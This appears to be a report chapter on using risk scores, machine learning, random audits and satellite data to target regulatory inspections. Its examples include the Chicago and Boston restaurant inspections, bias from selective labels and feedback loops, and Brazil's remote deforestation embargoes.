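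Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated the effect of OSHA inspections using those that the agency had assigned at random. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 per cent. They then used machine learning to predict how many injuries an inspection of each workplace would prevent. If OSHA had inspected the workplaces with the highest predictions, it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This second method is easier for other agencies to use, because they can predict injuries from ordinary records but need randomised inspections to estimate how many an inspection prevents.

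The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a summary by the same researchers, estimates the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in social benefits over a decade. The researchers calculated these figures from past data, and OSHA did not use the new list to send out inspectors. Employers might also report fewer injuries if they knew that reports made an inspection more likely.

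### Ranking ten restaurants

Suppose a department oversees ten restaurants and has time to inspect four. Each restaurant's risk score is its violation points from the last inspection plus one point for every 100 days since then. The last column of the table shows what an inspector would find today, which the department does not know when it chooses. All the figures are invented.

| Restaurant | Days since last visit | Points last time | Risk score | Violation today |
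|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 0 | 4.2 | No |
| B | 390 | 2 | 5.9 | No |
| C | 360 | 5 | 8.6 | Yes |
| D | 330 | 1 | 4.3 | No |
| E | 270 | 7 | 9.7 | No |
| F | 240 | 0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| G | 180 | 9 | 10.8 | Yes |
| H | 150 | 3 | 4.5 | No |
| I | 90 | 6 | 6.9 | No |
| J | 60 | 1 | 1.6 | No |

G, E, C and I have the highest scores, and two of them have a violation, so the hit rate is 50 per cent. Oldest-first selection sends inspectors to A, B, C and D, for a hit rate of 25 per cent. Random selection would average 30 per cent, the share of violators in the whole group. With so few restaurants, one different result would change the comparison. A real test therefore needs hundreds of inspections, all made after those used to build the score.

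A score based on past inspections will tend to miss premises that have a violation but a clean record. An agency can set aside a few visits for random checks to estimate how many of these there are. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between using what the agency already knows and gathering new information.

The hit rate also depends on capacity. If the department could visit all ten restaurants, every method would have a hit rate of 30 per cent, and the ranking would affect only the order of visits. Hit rates are therefore hard to compare between systems with different tasks. Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that flagged restaurants whose visitors later searched Google for symptoms of food poisoning. Inspectors found violations in 52.3 per cent of the places it flagged, compared with 22.7 per cent on routine visits. But Kannan, Shapiro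 and Bilgic (2019) point out in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that FINDER led to only 132 inspections, while the city made 9,495 routine ones.

### Chicago's simulated trial

Chicago inspects every food business eventually, so its model changes only the order of inspections. The city trained the model on 17,075 inspections from 2011 to 2014 and tested it on 1,637 from September and October 2014. The test was a simulation, although the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* calls it a pilot. Inspectors made their visits in the usual order, and analysts later sorted the same visits by risk score to see when inspectors would have found each violation.

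In the first half of the period, inspectors had found 141 of the 258 businesses with critical violations, or 55 per cent. Under the re-sorted schedule, they would have found 178, or 69 per cent, and reached violators 7.4 days earlier on average. But the standard deviation was 25 days, so if the differences followed a bell curve, inspectors would have visited about 38 per cent of the violators later than they actually did.

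The simulation assumes that an inspector who found a violation in late October would also have found it in early September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, partly because food temperature violations are more common in summer.

Their main objection is that the model used the inspector's group to predict violations. The city had sorted inspectors into six groups, named after colours, to protect their identities. In the table, the coefficient is the group's weight in the model.

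| Inspector group | Inspections in training data | Share with a critical violation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 |

The model is a logistic regression, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of a violation by *e*^*b*. A critical violation at the last inspection has a coefficient of 0.427, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Replacing an inspector labelled "brown" with one labelled "purple" multiplies them by about 17, although nothing about the restaurant has changed.

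Sorting the training inspections by inspector group alone would have put about 76 per cent of the violators in the first half. This test favours the groups, because the city formed them from the same data. Still, the result suggests that much of the model's 69 per cent came from data on who did the inspecting.

Accounts differ on which inspector the model uses. Kannan and colleagues describe the variable as the group that last inspected the restaurant, while the city lists it as the inspector assigned. If the city's description is right, the model partly predicts how strict the coming inspection will be.

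Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, looked at restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited and concluded that the inspectors, not the restaurants, explained the difference in violation rates. The purple group of inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city, so the model scheduled inspections there earlier and those in other areas later. In simulations covering 16 periods of 60 days, the usual schedule treated all nine parts of the city about equally, but under the model, inspectors reached violators in two parts at least ten days later than the city average. The researchers found only small differences by race and income, but were unsure whether their method could measure these properly.

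Removing the inspector groups from the model reduced the gaps between them but did not close them, because other variables were correlated with the groups. Keeping the model but sorting visits only within each group worked better. It almost removed the gaps and gave up only some of the gain in speed. It is also more practical, because the city's simulation moved the strictest inspectors' visits to the front and did not account for whether they had time to make them all.

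After the city began using the model in January 2015, inspectors found several kinds of critical violation more often on routine visits. If they were catching problems earlier, they should have found fewer when they responded to complaints, but they found violations more often on those inspections too. Better training or a change in the mix of restaurants could explain both increases, so Kannan and colleagues could not tell whether the model had worked.

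### Boston's inspectors and the list

Boston held a public contest for a model that could predict violations using past inspections and reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate restaurants. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) report in *Crowdsourcing City Government* that more than 700 people signed up and 23 submitted final algorithms. The organisers tested these on 364 inspections from the six weeks after the deadline, and Yelp paid the three winners $5,000 in total.

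The inspectors had found 3,604 violation points at those 364 restaurants. The organisers estimated that inspectors would have found 5,406 points, or 50 per cent more, in 364 visits chosen by the winning algorithm, and 32 per cent more in visits chosen by the runner-up. These estimates rely partly on predictions for restaurants that nobody visited in the test period.

The city then tried the approach in the field. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) first described the study. In February and March 2016, inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, also ranked them, using Yelp data as well. The city mixed the top restaurants from all three rankings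 in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list. It told them that data had helped to choose some of the restaurants, but not that an algorithm had ranked them.

The results in the table come from a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), and cover restaurants in the top 20 of at least one ranking.

| Who ranked it in the top 20 | Restaurants | Inspected | Average violation points |
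|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| More than one | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Both algorithms picked restaurants with far more violations than the inspectors did, and the Yelp data seemed to add almost nothing. The sample is too small to be sure about the Yelp data, since the confidence interval for the difference between the algorithms runs from about −4 to +4 points.

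Inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant chosen by an algorithm as one they had chosen themselves. If the unvisited restaurants resembled the visited ones, following the mixed list would have raised the average for restaurants on only one ranking from 8.0 to 8.8 points. A list drawn only from the algorithms would have raised it to almost 12. Inspectors' departures from the list therefore lowered the average less than the decision to fill much of the list with their own choices, which the experiment needed for comparison.

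The inspectors mostly cited distance as their reason for departing from the algorithms' lists, but an unvisited restaurant on a list was often closer than the one they went to next. They also did not clearly favour overdue inspections or more serious violations. In the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors were partly pursuing the department's other goals but did not serve those goals much better overall. Boston later dropped the programme and went back to scheduling by complaints and the required number of visits.

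Agencies can still let inspectors depart from the list. An official in another city pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits as the season approaches, which a model could easily miss. An agency can require inspectors to record a reason for each departure, then compare what each inspector finds on and off the list. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. If inspectors vary as much, agencies should give more freedom to the few who do better than the model.

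### Scoring with little data

The Boston result suggests that a small department could start with a spreadsheet of past violations. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) provides further evidence for simple rules from 7,953 inspections in Santa Clara County, California. Its risk score gives a bad inspection result less weight as it ages. Using this score to select 30 per cent of the inspections caught 49 per cent of major violations, 1.6 times as many as expected from random selection. Visiting every restaurant that had scored below 90 caught 65 per cent with 36 per cent of the inspections, 1.8 times as many as expected from random selection.

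The researchers also report that scheduling inspections by their score found violations 69 days sooner than oldest-first scheduling. However, they compare a schedule covering 30 per cent of the inspections with one covering all of them, so the figure does not show which method is faster with the same number of inspectors.

The researchers separately checked eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin, and the score had flagged none of them. Adding customer reviews would have flagged seven, an average of 117 days before closure, along with two of a handful of comparison restaurants. Eight closures are too few for a reliable rate. The researchers also found that an early version wrongly counted reviews from before the last inspection, even though an inspector had since checked the kitchen, which made one warning look 100 days earlier than it was. Others could easily repeat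 this error.

Some regulators have no useful inspection history but receive plenty of complaints. Ribas and Bermudez (2022), in *Risk-based regulation for all*, developed a score for Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, that compares each municipality's complaint rate with the rate in the places connected to it:

*d*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ ÷ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the complaint rate in municipality *i*. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, show how strongly each other municipality *j* is connected to *i*, for example because people travel there for goods and services.

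Suppose town A has 90 complaints per million customers. Its two connected towns have 40 and 60, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so its expected rate is 45 and its score is 90/45 = 2. Town B has 200 complaints per million, but its connected towns have 220 and 180 with equal weights, so its expected rate is also 200 and its score is 1. Inspectors who ranked towns by complaint rate would go first to B, where the cause is probably regional, rather than to A, which has the higher score and where something local seems to be wrong.

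Ribas and Bermudez use a ratio because a difference would treat 2 complaints against an expected 1 the same as 101 against 100. But ratios are unstable in small places. In a town with 10,000 customers, a single complaint is 100 per million, so an agency should set a minimum number of complaints before it acts on the score.

Anyone can check this calculation by hand, and it depends on who complains rather than on how strict past inspectors were. Kannan and colleagues cite research in which residents were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

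### Pilots, routine use and abandoned systems

A published model does not always lead to a working system. The table distinguishes between the two for the agencies discussed here and includes the British food-hygiene tool and the Spanish labour inspectorate's letters described earlier.

| Agency | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, food | Model ranks routine visits | Routine use from 2015 |
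| OSHA, workplaces | Priority to high past injury rates | Routine use; researchers were still proposing machine learning in 2024 |
| Spain, labour | Data matching selects companies for letters, then visits | Routine use in 2024 |
| Boston, food | Two algorithms add to inspectors' lists | Pilot in 2016, later abandoned |
| Britain, food | Model predicts hygiene ratings | Proof of concept, never used live |
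| Anatel, telecoms | Complaint ratio | Demonstration on 2021 data |
| Santa Clara County, food | Past scores and customer reviews | Researchers' test on past data, 2026 |

American health departments have mostly stayed with simple methods. For the 2022 draft of the Boston study, the researchers interviewed 29 departments covering 37 cities. Seven used some kind of data-driven algorithm, and all that had tried a sophisticated one had gone back to something simpler. Departments without an algorithm mostly thought they lacked the data or technical skill, although every department had its own inspection records. About three quarters of the 29 were behind on their required inspections.

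Even when a department routinely uses an algorithm, it can have little effect on which premises inspectors choose. All 55 departments interviewed for the published version left inspectors considerable freedom to set their own priorities. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39 per cent of the 36 inspectors never looked at them, and only four used them every week.

These interviews took place before 2024, so they are a poor guide to how many inspectorates use such models now. The few more recent examples do not point to a rapid spread, and one of them, the Santa Clara score, is still only a researchers' test.

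## Testing a targeting model on incomplete inspection records

Chicago could test its model on old records because its inspectors reach every food business. Most inspectorates have only selective labels, meaning results only for the businesses they chose to inspect, so they cannot tell how many violators a risk score missed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in American bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial date only if the judge releases them. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a version of the problem since 1983 under the name verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients who already looked ill, they cannot tell how many cases a screening test misses.

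### What a hit rate leaves out

The problem can be stated in one line, adapted from *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026):

*Y* = *Z* × *V*

*V* is 1 if the premises violate a rule and 0 if they comply. *Z* is 1 if an inspector visits and 0 if nobody does. *Y* is the value recorded in the file, so a recorded 0 can mean either that the premises comply or that nobody inspected them.

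Suppose inspectors visit a share *q* of all premises and have a hit rate of *h*, while a share *m* of the unvisited premises violate the rules. The inspectors have then found this share of all violators:

*qh* ÷ (*qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*)

The agency knows *q* and *h* but not *m*. Suppose it oversees 10,000 premises, visits the 900 with the highest scores and finds 270 violators. Its hit rate is 30 per cent, however many of the other 9,100 premises have violations. The inspectors found every violator if none of those premises has a violation, about 75 per cent of violators if 1 per cent of them do, and about 3 per cent if all of them do.

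*Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar limits for the average loss in the worst cases. These limits would suit an agency that worries more about one factory explosion than a hundred missing signs. Without further data or assumptions, such limits are often too wide to be very useful.

### Adding random visits

Now suppose the agency also visits 100 premises drawn at random from the 9,100 with lower scores and finds violations at 10 of them. At that rate, about 910 of the 9,100 are violators, which makes about 1,180 in the whole group. The 900 visits chosen by score found 270 of these, or 23 per cent.

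If the agency had chosen 900 premises at random, it would have found about 9 per cent of the 1,180 violators. With a perfect score, it could have found only 900 of them, or 76 per cent, because it had no time for more visits. Using the score is therefore much better than choosing at random, but the agency would still miss most violators.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 violations. The table gives approximate 95 per cent intervals, and its second row applies if inspectors find a violation on 40 out of 400 random visits.

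| Random visits | Violation rate among the 9,100 | Violators among the 9,100 | Share found by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5–17.4% | 500–1,590 | 15–35% |
| 400 | 7.4–13.3% | 680–1,210 | 18–29% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many random visits. Henderson and colleagues cite American federal guidelines from 2018 that recommend estimating the rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. In the example, an inspectorate would need about 400 random visits to meet this standard.

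If the agency can make only 1,000 visits, it has to drop 300 of the 900 targeted ones, and it would choose those with the lowest scores. If 20 per cent of these have violations, the agency misses 60 violators but finds about 30 through the extra random visits, so its total falls from 280 to about 250. To avoid this loss, it could make 100 random visits a year and combine four years of results, provided the violation rate stays fairly steady.

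Random inspections also let an agency test a model before relying on it. Brazil's federal audit office, the CGU, chose local governments for corruption audits at random. Henderson and colleagues report that this let researchers estimate that a model would have caught nearly twice as much corruption. Customs agencies face the same choice between inspecting suspicious shipments and inspecting others to learn about them.

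### Feedback loops

Random visits matter more if an agency retrains its model on its own results. In October 2024, researchers and the provincial market regulator tried out a model-based inspection plan in Hangzhou, China. The model predicted a very low risk for fresh food stores, so the plan gave them no inspections, according to *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026). That may be sensible for a month, but if the regulator followed such a plan all year, it would have no new data on these stores and would not notice if they got worse.

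*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of loop with an urn of coloured balls. The paper is about police patrols, but the mathematics is the same for inspectors. The urn holds a red ball for each violation on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the agency draws a ball, sends its inspector to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the inspector finds a violation, the agency adds another ball of the same colour.

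Suppose 10 per cent of premises in each district violate the rules, but the agency has so far made 60 visits in A and 40 in B. It will have about 6 violations on record in A and 4 in B. If it divides the next 100 visits in the same proportion, it will again find about 6 in A and 4 in B. The agency can repeat this for years without learning that the districts are equally compliant.

If violation rates are equal, the long-run share of visits to A is random and follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. For 6 and 4 balls, the average is 60 per cent, but the share could plausibly settle anywhere between 30 and 86 per cent, and B has a one in four chance of ending up with more visits. If the agency starts with 600 and 400 balls instead, the share will almost certainly stay within 3 or 4 points of 60 per cent. A longer record of the same kind therefore makes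 the imbalance harder to shift.

If the violation rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits, even if the rates are 10 and 11 per cent. This can take a very long time. At those rates, if both districts start with ten violations on record and chance plays no part, the worse district's share of visits reaches two thirds only after the agency has recorded about 30,000 violations. Larger differences concentrate visits sooner. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, a fair division would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier area, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. An agency that always visits the district with the most recorded violations will send every inspector to A from the first day.

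Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the recorded violations before training the model on the rest. If A gets 60 per cent of the visits, the agency discards 60 per cent of the violations found in A and 40 per cent of those found in B. On average this leaves 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 violations in A and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 in B, which correctly makes the districts equal. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, used in survey statistics, has the same effect without throwing data away. It divides each count by the district's share of visits, and 6 ÷ 0.6 and 4 ÷ 0.4 are both 10.

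An agency can apply the correction to the data it feeds into commercial software without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues tried this in simulations with PredPol, a program for planning police patrols. With the correction, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

The correction works only if the agency knows how likely it was to visit each district, keeps visiting both, and finds violations at the true rate wherever it goes. Complaints from the public arrive without a visit, so they weaken the loop but do not remove it. The version of the correction that includes complaints assumes that people in both districts report problems at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if inspectors or the public treat the districts differently.

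### Records that reflect the inspector

Inspectors differ in strictness outside Chicago too. *Equity in the Bureaucracy* (Ho, 2017) analysed 58,594 routine restaurant inspections by 34 inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County. One inspector gave an average of 13.8 points for critical violations, while colleagues gave the same restaurants 11.5.

The county also ran a trial in which pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately. In 60 per cent of nearly 400 joint visits, they disagreed about at least one violation. They agreed much more closely on total scores, so a model that predicts total points has more reliable data to learn from than one that predicts a particular violation.

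Past scores predict later ones partly because the same inspector gave both. When the same inspector returned to a restaurant the following year, ten extra points in the first year went with about three extra points in the second. After the county moved inspectors to new areas, ten extra points went with about two. For Asian restaurants, the link between the old and new scores was no longer statistically significant.

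If strictness varies at random, it mostly makes a model less accurate, but it does more damage if the strict inspector always works in the same district. Suppose 10 per cent of premises violate in both district A and district B, but A's inspector cites 12 per cent and B's inspector cites 8 per cent. The uncorrected urn will eventually send every visit to A. With the correction, A still gets 60 per cent of visits, because 12 is 60 per cent of 12 plus 8. Random visits would not reveal the mistake either if each inspector stayed in the same district. The agency has to swap the inspectors, send both to the same places, or rely on restaurants that several inspectors have already visited, as Ho did in Seattle and Singh and colleagues did in Chicago.

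Adding more data to the score may not help. An input such as the district can improve a model's predictions of what inspectors will write down but worsen its ranking of restaurants by actual hygiene. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions the common view that a risk model should use all available data. In the Santa Clara study, Bhat and colleagues found that a restaurant's long-run rate of major violations did not measurably improve a score based on recent inspections.

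### Complaints and online reviews

Reviews and complaints reach an agency without a visit, so they seem to avoid the problem of selective labels. An early study by Kang and colleagues reported that the words in Yelp reviews could identify unhygienic Seattle restaurants with 83 per cent accuracy, better than past inspections could. Altenburger and Ho repeated the analysis in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019) and found that the result depended on the choice of test cases.

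Kang and colleagues had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections. Half had more than 50 violation points and the other half had none, so the model was never tested on an average restaurant. They had also taken the clean inspections in file order, so many came from the same few restaurants. When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean inspections at random, accuracy using review words fell to 69 per cent, slightly below the 71 per cent using inspection history. On the full data, the figures were 62 and 67 per cent. Adding reviews to the inspection history and basic facts about the restaurant did not significantly improve the predictions.

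Reviews can also bring customers' prejudices into enforcement. In a 2019 article for Food Safety News, Altenburger and Ho describe research that compared more than 77,000 New York inspections with food poisoning complaints, and the Seattle inspections with Yelp reviews. Asian restaurants drew more complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score.

This would not prove prejudice if inspectors were more lenient towards Asian restaurants, a possibility Ho himself raises. But customers rarely see the kitchen, and they tend to blame the last meal they ate even though food poisoning often takes days to develop. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence that the inspectors are wrong.

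Removing the bias with statistics is difficult. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho examined a method that includes the contested characteristic (here, whether a restaurant is Asian) when fitting the model and then averages over it when making predictions. The method may not work well if Asian and other restaurants differ greatly in their remaining data, because the model then has to make predictions for combinations it has hardly seen.

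Many restaurants also have no reviews to analyse. Ho found that zero was the most common number of reviews for a King County restaurant, and that 100 of the roughly 6,000 restaurants had received over a quarter of all reviews. He calculated that targeting by reviews would move inspectors away from areas with more minority, immigrant and less educated residents. Relying on reviews could therefore lead agencies to suspect Asian restaurants too much and inspect too little in neighbourhoods where many immigrants live.

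Newer research suggests a narrower use for online reviews. *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (INFORMS, 2026) reports that reviews in New York contain information about pests, spoiled food and food temperature, but little about problems customers cannot see. An agency could treat a review that mentions cockroaches as a reason to visit without treating a lack of such reviews as a sign of good hygiene.

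### Firms that learn the score

Restaurants respond to what others can observe and when they can observe it. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, the study behind the INFORMS announcement, found that restaurants more visible on review sites had fewer violations of the kinds that reviews reveal. The improvement is real, but reviews give owners no reason to fix hidden problems. A researcher quoted in Lab Manager's *Customer Reviews and Health Inspections Drive Consistent Good Hygiene at Restaurants* estimates from the wording of reviews that hygiene deteriorates in roughly 30 per cent of New York restaurants within 90 days of certification. A factory might similarly cut its emissions only while a monitor is running.

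Firms that know their scores may stop complying if they are unlikely to be inspected. Suppose compliance costs €150, the fine is €2,000 and owners care only about money. They will comply if the chance of a visit is above 7.5 per cent. In the example with 10,000 premises and 1,000 visits, owners who do not know their score expect a 10 per cent chance of a visit, so they comply. If the agency publishes the scores, the 900 firms at the top know that an inspector will come, so they comply too. The other 9,100 face a risk of only 1.1 per cent, or an expected fine of €22, and stop complying. Inspectors who follow the scores then visit compliant premises, and the agency would need at least 683 random visits to deter the rest.

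Real owners also care about their customers and their reputation, so the effect will be weaker. The effect also depends on what goes into the score. An owner might lower the score by repairing a fridge, which makes the food safer, or by reopening under a new company name, which only erases the record.

Firms can also work together to influence the data. Henderson and colleagues describe a group of similar firms that pool their money to fight every audit. If enough of these audits end without a penalty, the model will rate the group as not worth auditing, and the agency may never audit it again.

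*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses models that change people's behaviour and whose users see outcomes only for the cases they select. The aim is a stable model, one that remains the best choice for the data its own use produces. Training only on the selected cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one. In one example, the model selects a single type of case, every observed outcome is positive, and retraining makes it as confident as its settings allow.

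### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | Unseen violators | Feedback loop | Differences between inspectors | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random visits | Yes | Yes, with weighting | No | Partly |
| Weighting by visit probability | Only where a visit was possible | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing inspection teams | Partly | No | No | No |
| Expectation-maximisation | Partly, under assumptions | Partly | No | No |
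| Rotating inspectors | No | No | Yes | No |
| Secret or changing criteria | No | No | No | For a time |

Weighting by visit probability is the Horvitz–Thompson method applied to individual premises. In the example with 1,000 visits, the 900 premises with the highest scores were certain to be visited, so each counts once. Each of the other 9,100 had a 100 in 9,100 chance of a visit, so each one visited counts 91 times. The estimated total is 270 × 1 + 10 × 91 = 1,180, as before. One more violation in the random sample would have raised the estimate by 91.

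*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) points out that the weights become unstable when some premises have almost no chance of a visit. With a strict cut-off and no random visits, the method gives no information about premises below the cut-off. Old records are a problem even above the cut-off if inspectors chose premises because of a smell or rumour that nobody recorded. *Algorithmic Frontiers* shows that, in such cases, researchers may be able to calculate only a range for a model's performance.

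An agency can avoid this by choosing whom to inspect partly at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who always investigate the most suspicious claims may learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends selecting each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted risk, so that a claim with a risk of 0.4 is twice as likely to be investigated as one with a risk of 0.2, but either can be selected. In simulations, selecting claims this way revealed the right pattern, though the paper leaves a mathematical proof to future work.

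An agency can test a targeting model without new inspections by comparing decision-makers, if some have made many more visits than others. Bail researchers use cases decided by lenient judges, who release more defendants, so more outcomes are known. An inspectorate can similarly use a team that visits most of its premises. Suppose the agency divides 2,000 premises at random between two teams. Team A makes 800 visits, while team B makes 300 and finds 45 violators. Analysts then pick the 300 premises with the highest scores from the 800 that A visited. If A found 60 violators among those 300, the score did better than B's own choices. This comparison assumes that the teams are equally strict, and it doesn't cover the 200 premises that A skipped. Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed more rigorous methods for testing models on selective records. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when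 humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomes these methods as an improvement on current rules of thumb.

Expectation-maximisation replaces missing inspection results with estimates. In Chang and Wiens's version, an analyst first fits one model to predict violations, using the inspected businesses, and another to predict which businesses get inspected. The analyst then gives each uninspected business its predicted probability of a violation, say 0.2, in place of the missing result. The analyst refits the first model to the real results and the estimates, updates the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. During refitting, a penalty lowers the estimates for uninspected businesses of a kind that inspectors often visit, because a simple model tends to overestimate the risk of such businesses relative to others.

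The method assumes that the recorded characteristics are enough to predict a violation, and that group membership affects the chance of inspection but not the violation. Chang and Wiens tested it on simulated data and on hospital records with partly simulated outcomes. In these tests, it reduced the differences between groups and remained about as accurate overall. If a type of business has no chance of a visit, the penalty disappears, leaving only the model's original estimate.

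Experts can supply some of the missing results. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks doctors to judge how patients would have recovered if treatment had continued, and reports these uncertain cases separately. Inspectors could make similar guesses about premises they have not visited, but a model trained on those guesses would also copy any prejudice the inspectors share.

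Keeping a score's criteria secret makes the score harder to game, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Firms can still work out some of the criteria by comparing who gets inspected. Changing the criteria every year makes what they learn less useful, although it also makes results harder to compare over time. An agency can be completely open about its random visits, since a firm that knows there will be 400 still does not know whether it will get one.

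## Satellites and sensors in environmental enforcement

Satellites pass over every farm in the Amazon, whether or not anyone suspects the owner. Selective labels are therefore less of a problem for a forest agency than for a restaurant inspectorate, but the agency still has to use the images to build a case against someone.

An analyst or a program first compares a new image with an older one. Leaves reflect far more near-infrared light than red light, while bare soil reflects only a little more, so a common measure is

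(near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

A patch of forest that reflects 45 per cent of near-infrared light and 5 per cent of red light scores 0.8 on the normalised difference vegetation index. If it reflects 30 and 20 per cent after clearing, the score falls to 0.2. This drop suggests that the trees are gone, but it does not show who felled them or whether they had a permit. The agency has to match the patch to a land register and a permit database, confirm the result and choose a sanction. Other kinds of monitoring follow similar steps.

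| | Reading | Matched to | Usual confirmation | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest clearing, Brazil | Satellite images | Land register and permits | Expert at a screen | Embargo, then perhaps a fine |
| Waste water, US | The plant's own samples | The plant's permit | Agency staff, sometimes a visit | Warning, order or fine |
| Chimney emissions, China | Sensor in the chimney | The plant | Officials check the record | Order or fine |
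| Methane leak | Infrared image | Nearby oil or gas site | The operator investigates | Repair, if the operator responds |

### How Brazil embargoes land from a desk

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, tracks forest clearing in the Amazon with two systems. DETER issues quick alerts about fresh clearings, and PRODES measures each year's total more carefully. Ibama, the federal environment agency, uses this information to fine offenders, seize machinery and embargo cleared land, which means banning its use.

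Ibama explains its remote embargoes in a technical note attached to the Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), a letter to the Senate's agriculture committee. The agency starts from PRODES clearings, which specialists identify by eye. It checks federal and state databases for a clearing permit, then compares the patch with a register in which landowners declare their own boundaries. Since a 2024 decree, Ibama has been able to combine many patches with the same type of offence into one collective embargo. It groups them by municipality and announces the embargo in a public notice. Owners can contest it afterwards.

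The embargo covers only the illegally cleared area and does not affect subsistence farming or unrelated work on the property, according to legal text in a presentation by Ibama (2025). Imposing the embargo requires no site visit. A guide by MapBiomas (2023), a Brazilian land-mapping network, collects the federal and state rules that allow remote embargoes, along with court decisions that accept satellite evidence without an inspection. In Rio de Janeiro state, a rule by the environment agency Inea (2025) provides for software to generate the technical report. Agents still have to travel to seize a bulldozer. A fine requires an identified offender, and agents may be unable to identify one remotely if nobody has a clear title to the land.

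Embargoes cost Ibama much less to issue remotely than in the field. In Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026), Jair Schmitt, the agency's director of environmental protection, says an agent in the field issues about two embargoes a day at 50 reais per hectare, while one at a desk can issue up to ten at 3.54 reais per hectare. Ibama issues around 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering 500,000 hectares, and about half of them are remote. If the remote embargoes cover half of the area, they save the agency about 11.6 million reais a year.

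Ibama argues that an embargo is a precaution, not a penalty, so it can impose one without proving fault and before hearing the owner. But banks refuse loans on embargoed land, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may refuse its products. In a note, Ibama calls this economic harm a legitimate disincentive, which makes the embargo look rather like a penalty.

### How many embargoes might be wrong

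The note cites an overall accuracy of 94.5 per cent for PRODES, from a study of one state, Mato Grosso, in 2014. This figure also counts forest that the system correctly identified as uncleared, so it is of little use to an owner who wants to know how often an embargo is wrong. The note also gives an "inclusion" error of 1.5 per cent. In mapping, this usually means the false discovery rate, the share of mapped clearings that were not clearings.

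On that reading, about 15 of every 1,000 mapped clearings would be mistakes. Mongabay reports that around 90 per cent of Amazon clearing is illegal, so nearly 100 of the other 985 would be legal. If the permit check missed one in ten of those, it would add about ten wrong embargoes. The quality of the permit records therefore matters about as much as that of the images, but the note gives no error rate for the records.

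Ibama also argues that it is precise because its collective embargoes affect very few properties. In five Amazon states they covered 3,830 of about 839,000 registered properties, or 0.5 per cent. This shows that the agency uses collective embargoes sparingly, but not that it chose the right properties.

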